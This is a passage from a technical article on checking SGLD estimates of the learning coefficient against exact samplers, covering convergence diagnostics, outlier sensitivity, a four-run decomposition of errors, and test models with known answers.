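In a ten-dimensional version of Neal's funnel, the energy U varies enormously between the mouth and the neck, and the diagnostic is about 0.05. On the cross, U is about the same in the arms as in the centre, and only the width changes. The variance of U is therefore only 0.60, so the diagnostic is 1.25 even though the arms are very hard to sample.

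Checking for divergences, averaging (w − w*)·∇U(w), halving the step size and starting chains further along the valleys can all reveal failures that these diagnostics miss.

### How sampling error passes into the estimate

The estimator multiplies any error in the average loss by nβ. With 100,000 examples, an error of 0.0001 in the average loss changes λ̂ by 0.87. The effect of a few bad draws also depends on whether the estimator uses the average of the loss or its variance.

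Takio and Suzuki found a clear example while fitting a mixture of four normal distributions to 1,500 data points, where the true λ is 1.25. They compared their own estimator, which uses the average loss, with Imai's, which uses the variance. In three consecutive runs of 4,000 draws each, the estimates were:

| Run | From the average | From the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| 184 | 1.59 | 4.07 |
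| 185 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Takio and Suzuki traced the jump in run 184 to anomalous draws. If about 5% of the draws had nβL values seven or eight units too high, this would explain both errors. When they added 50 artificial outliers to a normal run and moved them further out, the average-based estimate changed in proportion to the distance and the variance-based estimate in proportion to its square. The estimator of Lau and colleagues also uses the average, so it should be as robust as the average-based estimate.

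The variance is still useful as a check. When m = 1, nβ times the excess loss has a mean and a variance that are both about λ, so the two estimates should roughly agree. On a quadratic loss, if SGLD's bias multiplies the mean by some factor, it multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. In the earlier example with minibatches and εκ = 0.04, the mean is 59.3 and the variance is 70.3. A variance well above the mean therefore suggests either outliers or a biased sampler.

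This check requires full-data losses, because minibatch noise would increase the variance. Minibatch losses can also make the average noisier. With noisy labels, averaging the losses of 5,000 random minibatches of 500 examples adds a standard error of about 3.9 to λ̂. Lau and colleagues describe cycling through a fixed division of the dataset, which removes most of this noise over complete passes, but their pseudocode draws random minibatches.

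The baseline L_n(w*) matters even more. Hitchcock and Hoogland give a formula that subtracts the loss of the first minibatch. With 100,000 examples and noisy labels, a baseline computed from 500 of them would have a standard error of about 275 in units of λ̂. SGLD and the exact sampler should both subtract the same full-data baseline.

### Separating the causes of a difference

A single comparison between SGLD and NUTS mixes several errors together. Four runs on the replica can separate them:

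1. SGLD with minibatches.
2. The same update with full-data gradients and no accept-reject test.
3. MALA.
4. MALA or NUTS run until the checks above indicate convergence.

The first three runs should start at w* and use the same step size, number of steps and burn-in, so that they have the same chain time Tε. The difference between the first and second is then due to minibatch noise, and the difference between the second and third is due to step-size bias. The difference between the third and fourth shows how much the short chain has left unexplored.

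Consider a hypothetical replica with 5,000 examples, minibatches of 25, β = 0.087 and γ = 1. Suppose that its loss is quadratic, with curvature 1 in 100 directions. In another 100 directions the curvature is so small that nβ times the curvature is 1. The short runs take 2,000 steps with ε = 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ and discard the first 90%. Averaged over many chains, the results would be:

| Run | Steep directions | Shallow directions | λ̂ |
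|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 59.1 | 7.4 | 66.5 |
| Full-data gradients, no test | 50.4 | 7.4 | 57.8 |
| MALA, same chain time | 49.9 | 7.4 | 57.3 |
| NUTS at convergence | 49.9 | 25.0 | 74.9 |

Minibatch noise raises the SGLD estimate by 8.7 and step-size bias raises it by 0.5, while the short chain lowers it by 17.6. Someone who compared only SGLD and NUTS would find SGLD 11% too low and might decide to run it for longer, but at convergence SGLD would give 84.1, which is 12% too high. Larger minibatches and a longer run are both necessary. The gauge would read about 0.99 on the original SGLD run, which would not indicate that either change is needed.

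In practice, λ̂ would be a single number with random error, not split into contributions from steep and shallow directions. In this example, the estimate from a single short chain has a standard error of about 4, which would hide the step-size bias of 0.5. Running several chains and using the same random noise for each method makes small differences easier to detect.

Comparing SGLD and MALA again at convergence helps test this explanation. In the example, SGLD's estimate is 9.2 higher than MALA's in both comparisons. If the difference had changed greatly, the bias would depend on where the chain had been, as it might in a valley that narrows.

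### A control with a known answer

Agreement between two samplers is weak evidence if their code shares a mistake, such as the wrong β. Testing them on a model with a known answer can expose the mistake. For a two-parameter loss, averaging nβL over a fine grid with weights exp(−U) gives a reference value. For the cross with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a grid from −5 to 5 in each direction with a spacing of 0.005 has about four million points and gives 0.390.

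The chains should match this average, not the true λ of 1/2.

The polynomial networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues provide flatter test cases. All the learning coefficients that they computed for these networks fit the formula

λ = 3(r − 1) / ( 4(r^L − 1) ),

where r is the activation degree and L is the depth. At depth 2 and degree 2, their exact algorithm took 0.06 seconds, while SGLD took 430 seconds on different hardware. A control like this adds very little to the computation.

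A small deep linear network is closer to a real network, but its minimum must be chosen carefully because the standard formula gives the smallest local coefficient. It is also best to choose a network with m = 1. For two layers of equal width, work by Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe implies that m = 1 at the most degenerate minima if the width minus the rank of the true function is even, and m = 2 if it is odd. The labels should be as noisy as those in the real problem.

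### What each outcome supports

| Outcome on the replica | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD agrees with MALA at matched time and with the converged exact chains | SGLD's sampling error is small at these settings. The estimate may still differ from λ because of γ, multiplicity or the dataset. | Use a similar step size relative to the sharpest curvature, fraction of data per minibatch and chain time on the large network, and check the gauge there. |
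| SGLD is higher than MALA at matched time | Minibatch noise or the step size has raised the estimate. The full-data run without a test shows which. | Use larger minibatches or smaller steps, keeping Tε the same. |
| SGLD agrees with MALA at matched time but is lower than the converged chains | The SGLD chain is too short. An accept-reject test would not help. | Run SGLD for longer, or report Tε as part of what the estimate measures. |
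| SGLD is lower than MALA at matched time | A quadratic would not produce this. The baselines or targets may differ, or SGLD may have found a region of lower loss. | Check the code on the control and look at the loss series. |
| SGLD agrees with the converged chains but not with MALA at matched time | Errors in opposite directions have probably cancelled. | Correct the bias before lengthening the chain. |
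| The exact chains disagree with one another | There is no reliable reference value, so the comparison says nothing about SGLD. | Reduce the step size, run for longer or use a simpler replica. |
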